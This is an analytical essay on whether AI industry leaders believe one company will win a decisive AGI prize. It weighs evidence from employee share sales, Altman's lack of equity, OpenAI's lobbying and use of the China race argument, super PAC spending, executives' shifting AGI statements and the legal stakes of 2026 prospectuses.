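Even a strong believer should usually sell most of her shares. The Kelly rule gives the fraction of wealth a person should put into a risky bet to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over many such bets. The rule assumes that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable, so a person who follows it never risks everything on a bet that might fail.

Imagine an OpenAI engineer who sees a 20% chance that her shares will be worth 20 times as much and an 80% chance that they will be worth nothing. On average she expects to get back four times what she puts in, which is an extraordinarily good investment. If she keeps a fraction f of her wealth in the shares, the rule tells her to maximise

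0.2 ln(1 + 19f) + 0.8 ln(1 − f).

The answer is f = 3/19, or about 16% of her wealth. If she has $20 million in shares and $1 million elsewhere, she should keep about $3.3 million in shares and sell the other $16.7 million, or 83% of her holding.

If her chance of success is p, the best fraction becomes (20p − 1)/19, which is zero when p is 5%. A colleague who saw only a 5% chance of success should therefore sell everything. An outsider who learned that one had sold 83% of her shares and the other 100% might conclude that both had lost faith, although the first thought success four times as likely as the second did.

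Keeping shares could be stronger evidence. Under the Kelly rule, the engineer would need to be about 95% sure of success to justify keeping all $20 million. Few people are that sure, so an employee who keeps everything is probably not following the rule. She may want to avoid tax, expect a higher price at the listing, or not have thought about it.

Outsiders can't make even this calculation, because nobody has published how many shares each seller kept. Selling $11 million in shares would nearly empty a $12 million holding but barely reduce a $200 million one. Most of the sellers have also presumably never told an investor that nobody will catch OpenAI, so outsiders can learn little from their decisions about the executives who talk about AGI in public.

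### Altman's missing shares

Altman, the best-known of those executives, has almost nothing to sell. In October 2026 he confirmed that he still had no direct stake in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator (Dina 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). His salary is $76,000.

OpenAI's board discussed giving Altman shares in 2024, when investors were worried that he had none, according to Fortune (2024). A source told the magazine that Altman had resisted, saying that people who didn't understand his motivation to reach helpful AGI faster shouldn't invest. A venture capitalist told the magazine that a founder in his position would typically still own at least 7%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 7% would be worth $87.5 billion.

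Giving up that much is costly, but it doesn't show that Altman believes in a decisive prize, since that belief would have made the shares more attractive. It mainly suggests that money isn't his chief motive. He told Vanity Fair that it "would be closer to true" to say he does the job for power, and that he also wants the most interesting and impactful job in the world. An executive with those motives could still exaggerate the prize, because doing so helps OpenAI raise money and keeps him in the job.

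Altman could also gain financially from AI through the nuclear fusion company Helion, which could profit if data centres need more electricity. He has invested $375 million in it, according to Fortune (2025). Business Today (2026) reports that the directors who removed him in 2023 were uneasy about how little they knew of his investments, and that some felt unable to judge how he might benefit from deals he made for OpenAI. During the trial, Musk's lawyer challenged him for telling the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity without mentioning his indirect interest, according to The Mendocino Voice. However, Altman testified that he gave the original nonprofit $3.75 million and gave early employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that", Bloomberg reported.

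Altman now says that not taking shares in OpenAI was a mistake, because people distrust him for having none. Outsiders apparently find an executive who is trying to get rich easier to understand. But if he accepted a large grant now, it would be weak evidence about whether he believes in the prize, since he has already given a different reason for wanting shares.

### Patterns that would be more revealing

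Spending would be stronger evidence of belief in a decisive prize if it made no sense without one. For example, Meta might keep its chips for research when advertisers or other customers would pay to use them, or go on building after its advertising revenue fell. It might also pay far more to get a data centre six months earlier, since a company can tolerate that delay if it expects to share the market but not if it expects the winner to take everything.

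Investors' contracts can also reveal doubt. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's March round, but it has to pay $35 billion of that only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. An investor certain that OpenAI would win would have less need for those conditions.

The most persuasive thing executives could do with their own wealth would be to borrow money to buy more shares, or to choose shares over cash when the company offers either. Repeatedly declining to sell at a good price would also be some evidence of belief, if the executive had few other assets and no listing was expected. An executive who was lying, or indifferent to the truth, would tend to sell as much as possible whenever the company allowed it. A partial believer might sell nearly as much, so an outsider would need to see whether she kept a meaningful stake when she could have sold it all.

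How shareholders react when their company falls behind may be more informative. Employees of a losing lab should be desperate to sell if they think only the winner's shares will be worth anything, but they can wait if they expect several labs to share the market. Investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI in May 2026. The shares that OpenAI's staff sold that August amounted to about 0.8% of the company, down from about 1.3% in October 2025. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have limited how much staff could sell, and the price was about 6% below what private trades had implied in July. Still, it gives no sign that staff were rushing to sell because they thought second place would be worthless.

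## The race with China as an argument against regulation

AI executives usually tell investors that one company will win the prize and tell governments that one country will. If they change the claim to suit the audience, outsiders have some reason to think they choose it for its effect. OpenAI is the easiest company to check, because it has lobbied governments since at least 2022 and the rules it asked for have changed a great deal in that time.

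### From licences to a voluntary partnership

In 2022 OpenAI told European officials working on the EU's AI Act that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 shouldn't count as "high risk", a label that carried strict duties on transparency and human oversight. Perrigo (2023) published the seven-page paper OpenAI sent them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out an amendment OpenAI had opposed. Perrigo reports no argument about China or any prize, and an American lead would have had little appeal in Brussels.

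Altman sounded more supportive of regulation in Washington. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator Peter Welch compared this to licensing nuclear reactors, Altman called it "a great analogy", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He was already using the argument that countries are competing for the prize, but he still wanted the agency and raised the competition as a reason to design it carefully.

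At the same hearing, Altman more or less denied that a single company would win the prize. Senator Cory Booker asked whether he worried about a few corporations controlling AI. Altman said he expected only a small number of companies to build the most advanced models, but enough of them to give consumers a choice.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained to Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and then said no when they offered some. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since Altman wanted licences only above a threshold, and GPT-3 might well have fallen below it. Altman (2023) took a middle position in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators that June. He said that many existing laws already covered AI and asked for a "balanced approach" to new ones.

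In August 2024 California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, a bill that required extra safety checks on models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener. The company wanted federal rules instead, partly to help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, but that is a separate argument, because the United States would lose nothing to China if they moved to Texas.

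Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to California enforcing rules about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers but said little against the rules themselves. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's stance. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

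Seven months after asking for federal regulation in place of state regulation, OpenAI proposed something much lighter to the White House, a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Lehane (2025) signed the submission of 13 March 2025 as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs. Companies that joined would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, for which OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example. OpenAI also asked for government loans and tax credits for data centres, faster permits, and quicker security clearances for labs.

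OpenAI's submission relied heavily on the country version of the race argument. OpenAI said that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI was most emphatic about copyright. American AI companies say the doctrine of fair use allows them to train on copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI wrote that if they lost that right while Chinese developers used whatever data they liked, "the race for AI is effectively over. America loses".

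On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, where Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had suggested testing requirements for releasing powerful models.

Senator Maria Cantwell then asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should set standards for AI. The executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). In March OpenAI had wanted the federal government to coordinate technical standards for frontier models, and in 2024 it had endorsed a bill to make the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, more secure. Altman still accepted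 "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and he told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made a lot of sense.

By late 2026 he had partly returned to his earlier position. In October he told OpenAI's staff that he favoured an international inspectorate, and in November he and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. He also warned the staff about losing ground, but he was referring to OpenAI's race with other companies rather than the US race with China.

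### A country's lead and a company's lead

A country's lead is the lead of its best lab. Suppose OpenAI is ten months ahead of the best Chinese lab and Anthropic is nine months ahead. A rule that delayed only OpenAI by four months would cut the American lead by one month, because Anthropic would still be nine months ahead. If the rule delayed every American lab by four months, the lead would fall from ten months to six.

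The race with China is therefore a fair argument against rules that bind all American labs and no Chinese ones. OpenAI described state laws in roughly those terms, saying they would be easier to enforce against domestic companies. But the argument gives no reason to protect OpenAI in particular, and its strength depends on how long a rule would delay American labs. Altman told senators in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. OpenAI did so voluntarily, while Chinese competitors were already at work. A law requiring similar tests would not necessarily have delayed GPT-4 any further, and a lab can train its next model while it tests the last one.

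In his written statement of May 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman moved from arguing for the country's lead to arguing for his company's. Under a programme called OpenAI for Countries, he wrote, OpenAI would help foreign governments to build data centres. In return they would invest in Stargate, the $500 billion American infrastructure project that he had announced with Oracle and SoftBank, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". But a government could support American leadership just as well by investing in Google's or Anthropic's data centres, which would not help OpenAI.

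Altman added that these investments would create a "growing network effect for democratic AI". Amodei noted that monopolies usually come from network effects. If Altman is right, the company that owns the network would benefit first.

Politicians sometimes treat the two leads as one without being prompted. Senator Tim Sheehy told Altman and the other witnesses that they would win the race, "not us".

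OpenAI's account of AI economics suggests how someone could sincerely believe in both. OpenAI said in its March submission, and again in Altman's written testimony, that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and that the value of each further step is "super-exponential". Suppose each doubling of spending raises a model by one step, and models at successive steps are worth 1, 2, 8 and 64. A lab that always spends half as much as the leader stays one step behind. At first its model is worth half as much as the leader's, then a quarter, then an eighth.

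On those assumptions, the company or country that spends the most gets further and further ahead. Karpathy had described a similar mechanism to Musk in 2018. But OpenAI also said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year. A follower could sell a model as good as last year's best very cheaply, and many customers might be happy with it. OpenAI was also describing value to society, and competition could stop a lab from collecting much of that value.

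The narrowing lead is a problem for either version. If China can catch up from behind, the United States could presumably do the same after losing its lead, unless reaching AGI ends the race for good. Altman testified that he was confident of reaching AGI before President Trump left office. Neither he nor Lehane explained why the loser couldn't catch up afterwards.

### When the country could win and the company would pay

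Copyright is a better test than most of these policies because the country's interests differ from OpenAI's. Congress could let American labs train on any copyrighted work and require them to pay authors a set fee. That would give the labs as much data as their Chinese rivals, which is all the argument about China requires. OpenAI instead asked for fair use, under which it would pay nothing.

Fees would leave less money for chips, so a sincere believer could object to them. But a fee of 2% of revenue would hardly end the race, and OpenAI didn't discuss such a fee. At the May hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both urged senators to win the race with China and supported letting newspapers negotiate collectively with technology companies. This may have been easier for him to say because such payments would matter less to a company of Microsoft's size.

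OpenAI's position on exports is less revealing. It wanted to keep strict controls on chips for China and end the caps on how much computing power friendly countries could buy. Both policies would help OpenAI and, plausibly, the United States.

### Campaign money

Some of the same people have spent heavily on elections through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group launched that August with $100 million behind it and that it would oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. The group wants to prevent what the industry calls a patchwork of state rules, and it invoked China in its launch statement.

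The size of the group's funds depends on what is counted. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the official filings for 2025, including $12.5 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group claimed $125 million for the second half of that year, according to NOTUS (2026), but that figure includes nonprofit advocacy groups. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* reports that the two men had given another $25 million by April 2026. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million by late July, according to Americans for Financial Reform (2026).

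The money bought little in November 2026. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked at the twelve competitive races that AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money on and that had a result by the next morning, and found that the groups' side lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures combine the two industries, so they don't show AI's record separately. White's longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, notes that the groups did win all the races that were safe for their side.

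*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI groups were defeated. The South Carolina senator had received $4.5 million of AI money, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), and lost to an opponent whose advertisements attacked her over data centres. Newsweek also rated members of Congress on AI policy and classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then as "boosters". That figure is meaningful only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats.

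*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also emphasises anger about data centres. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), AI groups had noticed the backlash before the vote and were changing their tactics. So we can learn something from the results about voters' views on data centres and electricity prices, but very little about whether they believed in a race with China.

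The donations don't show what the donors believed. Brockman would have had good reason to give this much of his own money even if he expected AI to be an ordinary profitable business. If his OpenAI shares were worth $10 billion (an invented figure), his family's $25 million would pay for itself by preventing a law that cut the shares' value by a quarter of one per cent. His later support for limits on AI doesn't have to contradict the donations, since he could oppose fifty sets of state rules and still want one agreement among the leading labs.

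### From the pattern to a motive

Someone who thinks the race argument is strategic can first point out that its prominence changes with the audience. OpenAI's 2024 letter to Wiener contains the word "China" once. Its submission to the White House seven months later refers to China, its government or its ruling party more than thirty times in fifteen pages. Altman's written testimony two months after that doesn't mention China, though it warns against "authoritarian" AI.

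But the White House had asked for policies to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, a page that collects the replies. Anyone replying would probably mention China, the main rival. Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, opened it by saying that America had to beat China. Governments have funded AI races before. The AI Now Institute recalls that the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on a computing programme, partly for fear that Japan would dominate AI.

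Three documents from one company can't settle how much of the talk about China is due to the audience. The 2025 submissions are all public, but nobody appears to have published a study that codes them for race arguments. Just Security lists replies from universities, civil society groups and news publishers, which researchers could compare with those from AI companies. If groups with nothing to gain from looser rules wrote about China as often as the labs did, the question they were all answering would explain most of the labs' references to it. If the labs brought up China mainly when discussing rules that would cost them money, that would be good evidence of strategy.

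The second premise is that OpenAI kept its argument about China but reversed its conclusion about regulation. In 2023 Altman thought that America had to stay ahead of China and should license powerful models. By 2025 he still thought America had to stay ahead, but he opposed mandatory checks before release. AGI was also closer by his own account, which should have made the dangers that justified licensing more pressing.

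OpenAI could point to new evidence for changing its mind. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and R1 came close enough to the best American models to alarm many people in Washington. If the American lead had shrunk from two years to a few months, a six-month delay would have become much more dangerous. Trump took office the same day, and within days he had replaced a government that favoured some regulation of AI with one that wanted much less. Because the evidence and the incentives changed together, it is hard to tell which of them changed OpenAI's position. But OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 came before both changes, so R1's release can't be the reason the company began using competition with China as an argument against a state safety law.

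The third premise, that OpenAI's proposals suited OpenAI, is true but is weak evidence of insincerity, because a sincere believer in a national race would also oppose rules that slowed American labs and want cheap power and more data centres. The details of the proposals are more useful evidence. A believer who wanted one national standard in 2024 had no obvious reason to make it voluntary in 2025, and a believer worried about access to training data could have offered to pay for the data.

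The final premise is that someone who really feared losing to China would give something up to avoid it. OpenAI's defenders can reply that other companies making the same argument have backed rules, so the argument isn't merely an excuse to avoid regulation. Anthropic, for example, also warns about Chinese AI, but it has pushed for tighter export limits on advanced chips, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which became a California law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, records $20 million from Anthropic to Public First Action, which opposes Leading the Future.

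This reply helps Anthropic more than OpenAI. If a company can believe in the race and still accept a state safety law, believing in the race didn't force OpenAI to oppose one. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, though, so the comparison isn't exact. Anthropic also gave up little. It doesn't sell chips, and export controls hold back its Chinese rivals. It was already publishing a safety policy, so SB 53 mostly made its competitors do the same.

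OpenAI probably chose its arguments about particular laws for their effect. The best evidence is that it asked for federal rules when a state was about to act, and for a voluntary scheme once a friendlier federal government was in office. Its leaders' concern about China may still be sincere, since Altman raised it in 2023 even though it slightly weakened the case he was making for licences. None of this is strong evidence about whether he expects one company to win.

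When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, OpenAI will have a partly new audience. If the company then stops mentioning China while the Chinese labs stay just as close, the argument will look more like a tactic. But the new audience may be too similar to the old one to test this well, since Cantwell, a Democrat, also told the 2025 hearing that she wanted to win against China.

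## Executives who play down the prize, and companies that changed their message

OpenAI changed its arguments about regulation when its audience changed. If business interests explain the change, we would also expect executives who sell different things to describe the prize differently, even when talking about the same technology.

### What each of them sells

Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, which rents out computing power and offers customers AI models from several companies. In February 2025 he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI won't be winner-take-all. According to a summary by TBPN Digest (2025), he meant AI for businesses and still saw the consumer market as winner-take-all. He also dismissed AI labs' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking," according to Windows Central, and said he would rather see the world economy growing by 10% a year.

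That November, Windows Central reports, he warned that labs might suffer a "winner's curse", doing all the hard work on a model that is "one copy away from being commoditized". He allowed one exception, saying it would be "game, set, match" if a single model learned continuously from everybody who used it.

These views suit Microsoft, which can sell more cloud services if models are cheap and interchangeable. Nadella's remark about milestones suited it even more directly. Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose some of its access to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*), so he had good reason to say that a lab shouldn't judge its own AGI. But Microsoft had also invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to talk up the prize.

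Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to competing labs. In 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to him that AGI might mean an AI that could start, grow and run a billion-dollar company. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", according to AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads*, a hostile blog post. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", Information Age reports. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, which AkitaOnRails says were Nvidia's. The blog post also repeats a question from Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, about whether Huang has a financial incentive to say such things.

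Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has a commercial interest in part of the decisive-prize claim. Nvidia does best when many labs believe AGI is valuable and none has won. If one lab won everything, Nvidia would be left with one enormous customer that could dictate prices.

The hosts of TBPN, a technology talk show, drew a different conclusion from Huang's chip sales, arguing that he would keep every chip if he truly believed AGI was coming (TBPN Digest, *Breaking down the AI leadership landscape*, 2025). That inference seems hasty, because Nvidia would have to give up its main income and then overtake labs with years more experience. A believer could instead keep selling chips and buy shares in the labs.

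Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, which can rely on Google's revenue from search and advertising. At Davos in January 2026, he said current AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI and gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). His definition of AGI requires all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists, and he thought this might take one or two more breakthroughs.

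Altman and Amodei have long depended on outside investors. Amodei told the same Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

| Speaker | Main source of money | Position | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella | Cloud computing and software | AI for businesses won't be winner-take-all | February 2025 | Dwarkesh Podcast, TBPN Digest |
| Huang | Chips for competing labs | AGI has arrived; he named no winner | September 2026 | Information Age |
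| Hassabis | Google's revenue | 50% chance of AGI within the decade; a forecast about timing only | January 2026 | Kahn |
| Amodei | Investors, and increasingly customers | The field won't be a monopoly | February 2026 | Patel |
| Altman | Investors and customers | One company could come to dominate, which would be "terrible" | October 2026 | The News International |

### How well interests predict the positions

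Under a simple theory of incentives, executives who need investors should promise one big winner, and those with other income should doubt that there will be one. Nadella clearly fits the theory, and Amodei clearly contradicts it. Altman partly fits, because he thinks one company could dominate but says he doesn't want that. Huang and Hassabis don't address in their statements whether anyone will keep a lead.

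Financial incentives better explain what executives say about how near AGI is. In January 2026, the two executives who depended most on investors made bolder forecasts than Hassabis did. Huang also fits this pattern, because his customers buy more chips when they think AGI is close or already here.

A defender of the theory can explain any statement by choosing the relevant interest after hearing it. They could say that Amodei had competition authorities in mind, but would have said that he was courting investors if he had predicted a monopoly.

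The TBPN hosts placed a larger group of executives on a chart by how much they believe in AGI and how much their companies need it. Belief roughly matches need for six of the eleven people described in the summary of their discussion: Altman, Amodei, Nadella, Huang, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Tim Cook of Apple. The hosts thought that Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai believed in AGI without needing it. They thought Larry Ellison of Oracle was sceptical although his company was betting heavily on AI, and they put Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD near him. The chart is a poor test of whether belief follows interest, because six matches out of eleven is little better than chance and the hosts guessed some people's beliefs from their spending.

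Nadella himself has used incentives to explain what labs say. When Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 whether he believed the labs' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue, he asked what else anyone would expect from an independent lab trying to raise money. "They have to put some numbers out there," he said. He meant it kindly, and added that the labs had performed well so far.

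### Why the comparison can't show what causes what

Each of these five executives runs a different kind of business, so nobody can tell whether their beliefs shaped their businesses or came from them. Nadella, for example, may doubt that one model will win because Microsoft offers several, or his doubt may be why it offers them.

The case of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun shows that an executive's current interests can be a misleading guide to why he holds a view. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, a start-up building an alternative to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. He says such models will never reach human-level intelligence, and his company needs investors to agree. But Kahn reports that LeCun already held this view at Meta, before he had a start-up to fund. It made him unpopular there, and Meta's decision to commit fully to language models helped persuade him to leave in November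 2025.

Watching one person whose interests change is more useful than studying more executives. Labs attract believers in the first place, so a larger sample would have the same problem.

Nadella's interests changed in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement under which its payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on technological progress. The software developer Simon Willison concluded that the AGI clause had ended, though the companies had described it as unchanged two months earlier (Willison, 2026). If Nadella had played down the prize only because of that clause, he could then have stopped. But in June he told the Wall Street Journal that the public wouldn't tolerate a small group of companies capturing the technology's value, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella criticises the concentration of AI power*. This is weak evidence that he means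 it, since Microsoft still gains when customers can switch between models.

### August 2025: "not a super useful term"

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". His head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". That August, when CNBC asked him about AGI and OpenAI's new GPT-5 model, he said AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'*, 2025).

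Goldman described a wider retreat that month. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but he was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, both called AGI overhyped. But Goldman cites earlier, more enthusiastic statements only from Altman and Schmidt, so Ng and Sacks may not have changed their minds. Executives at Anthropic and DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled".

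GPT-5 had come out in early August and disappointed many people. Executives who followed the evidence might have concluded that AGI was further away. Dropping the subject would also have been convenient, because a lab that keeps talking about AGI invites people to compare its latest product with AGI.

Altman's later statements suggest that he had stopped using the term AGI but kept the forecast. He made his 2030 forecast, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, seven weeks after GPT-5 appeared. He had also played down AGI before. In late 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", according to Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. GPT-5 can't have caused that remark, because the model was released months later.

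Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, accused Altman of trying to avoid regulation. He told Goldman it was smarter for the companies "to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". That motive explains the silence well, but it fits badly with OpenAI's later statements. Altman soon resumed making public forecasts about superintelligence, which would alarm a regulator at least as much as AGI, and a year later OpenAI's president told reporters that AGI had probably arrived.

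The Microsoft contract also counts against the idea that Altman's remark was simply convenient for OpenAI. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause, which gave OpenAI bargaining power. By calling AGI a poor concept, Altman made the clause look slightly harder to defend.

### September 2026: "the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, Brockman ended a press briefing about Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves.

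There was new evidence behind the announcement. Astra can operate ordinary software, fill in a draft tax return and lay out a circuit board, and it helped improve a mathematical result about gaps between prime numbers. Before its release, Brockman had said that AI was 80% of the way to AGI. He thought it still lacked a connection to the world; *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* quotes him as saying that the models were smart but "not fully connected" to it. He then singled out Astra's use of computers as particularly important, which is roughly the ability he had said was missing. He also told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in a single moment but that it had come in pieces, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, and people who follow the evidence often make that kind of admission.

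But the Microsoft clause had also ended four months earlier, so by September declaring AGI could no longer set off a dispute over Microsoft's rights. While the clause was in force, OpenAI's staff had even debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler called it a marketing term.

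OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had announced new models the same week. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. He was confident that an eight-year-old could beat Astra at something trivial.

Shortly before the declaration, Altman told the Sources podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and that declaring it would have no significance. That was poor preparation if OpenAI planned the declaration as a sales pitch. Brockman probably believed what he said, at least by his own loose definition, given his account of what Astra added. The end of the contract helps explain why he felt free to say it.

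### The prize moves on

If Astra is AGI, OpenAI reached AGI first and should be extending its lead over rivals. But its best public model was level with Anthropic's on Epoch's index by late November. So either the first company to reach AGI doesn't win a decisive prize, or the advantage takes more than three months to appear.

People who still believe in the prize can also deny that Astra is AGI. Astra did very well on the ARC-AGI-3 test, but the foundation behind the test doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Others think AGI came much earlier. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do many things nobody had trained them to do. By that definition, OpenAI probably had the best AGI of 2023, and its lead lasted about a year.

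Many people in the industry now pin their hopes on something further off than AGI. Altman told the Sources podcast that his colleagues talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about AGI. On the day Astra came out, he was already warning that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*. Siegler thinks recursive self-improvement matters far more than any declaration of AGI, and notes that Astra was OpenAI's first release for which earlier models did much of the training supervision.

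There is a reasonable argument for moving the prize from AGI to recursive self-improvement, because a system could match people at most tasks without speeding up AI research. But someone who had always expected a permanent lead to come from that speed-up should have named recursive self-improvement as the milestone from the start.

Some people looked beyond AGI early. In January 2025, Son said that AGI was coming very soon but was "not the goal", because superintelligence would follow (Hanna and Bender, 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). No lab had yet declared AGI, so he wasn't changing the goal to excuse a failed prediction.

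An honest believer should still become less confident when a milestone passes without a winner. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance that a decisive prize exists, split equally between AGI, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence as the milestone that brings it, or about 17% each. AGI then arrives and nobody wins. Her confidence that a prize exists should fall to 40%, but the chance for each of the two remaining milestones should rise to 20%. She can sincerely be more excited about superintelligence than before, while thinking it less likely that there is a decisive prize.

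A sincere believer and a salesman would both talk more about superintelligence, so that alone doesn't show whether an executive believes the claim. An executive would reveal more by admitting that AGI had failed to produce a winner and that this had made him less sure. Altman's "whooshing by" remark came close, but it concerned AGI's effect on society, not which company had won.

Moving the prize from AGI to superintelligence was convenient for the labs. Once several of them have similar models, none can ask investors to pay more for being first to AGI, but each can still hope to be first to superintelligence. However, Altman's new description weakens the case for a decisive prize. If superintelligence arrives through continuous improvement, there may be no particular moment at which a company can be first, and its rivals will make the same progress a few months later.

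## The 2026 prospectuses of Anthropic and SpaceX

Brockman risked little more than ridicule when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era, but in 2026 two other companies had to describe AI in prospectuses, which shareholders can sue over. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's lab xAI in February, published its prospectus in May, and Anthropic followed in October.

### What a false statement can cost

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy newly registered shares sue over the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They can win if it misstated an important fact or misled them by leaving one out. They don't have to show that anyone meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

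Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If a false statement were discovered and the price fell to $50, buyers who still held their shares could claim up to $33 per share, or about $32 billion in total. Anthropic would not owe damages for any part of the fall that it could prove had another cause.

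Buyers have at most three years from the offering to sue, which limits the law's effect on claims about AGI. By November 2029 a court could easily establish whether Anthropic had signed the contracts it described, but probably not whether the first lab to reach some milestone would keep its lead.

Companies usually present claims like that as opinions, and the leading case on these is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* ruling of 2015. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The court ruled that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company is liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Elena Kagan's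 example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

Suppose Harriet Blum's prospectus said, "We believe that no rival will ever catch the first company to reach AGI." If she didn't believe it, her company would be liable. It might be liable even if she did, because of her chief scientist's memo about how quickly rivals catch up. Companies don't have to disclose every fact that weighs against an opinion, but investors might well expect to be told what the memo said. A careful lawyer would delete the sentence whatever Blum believed, so outsiders could infer little about her beliefs from its absence.

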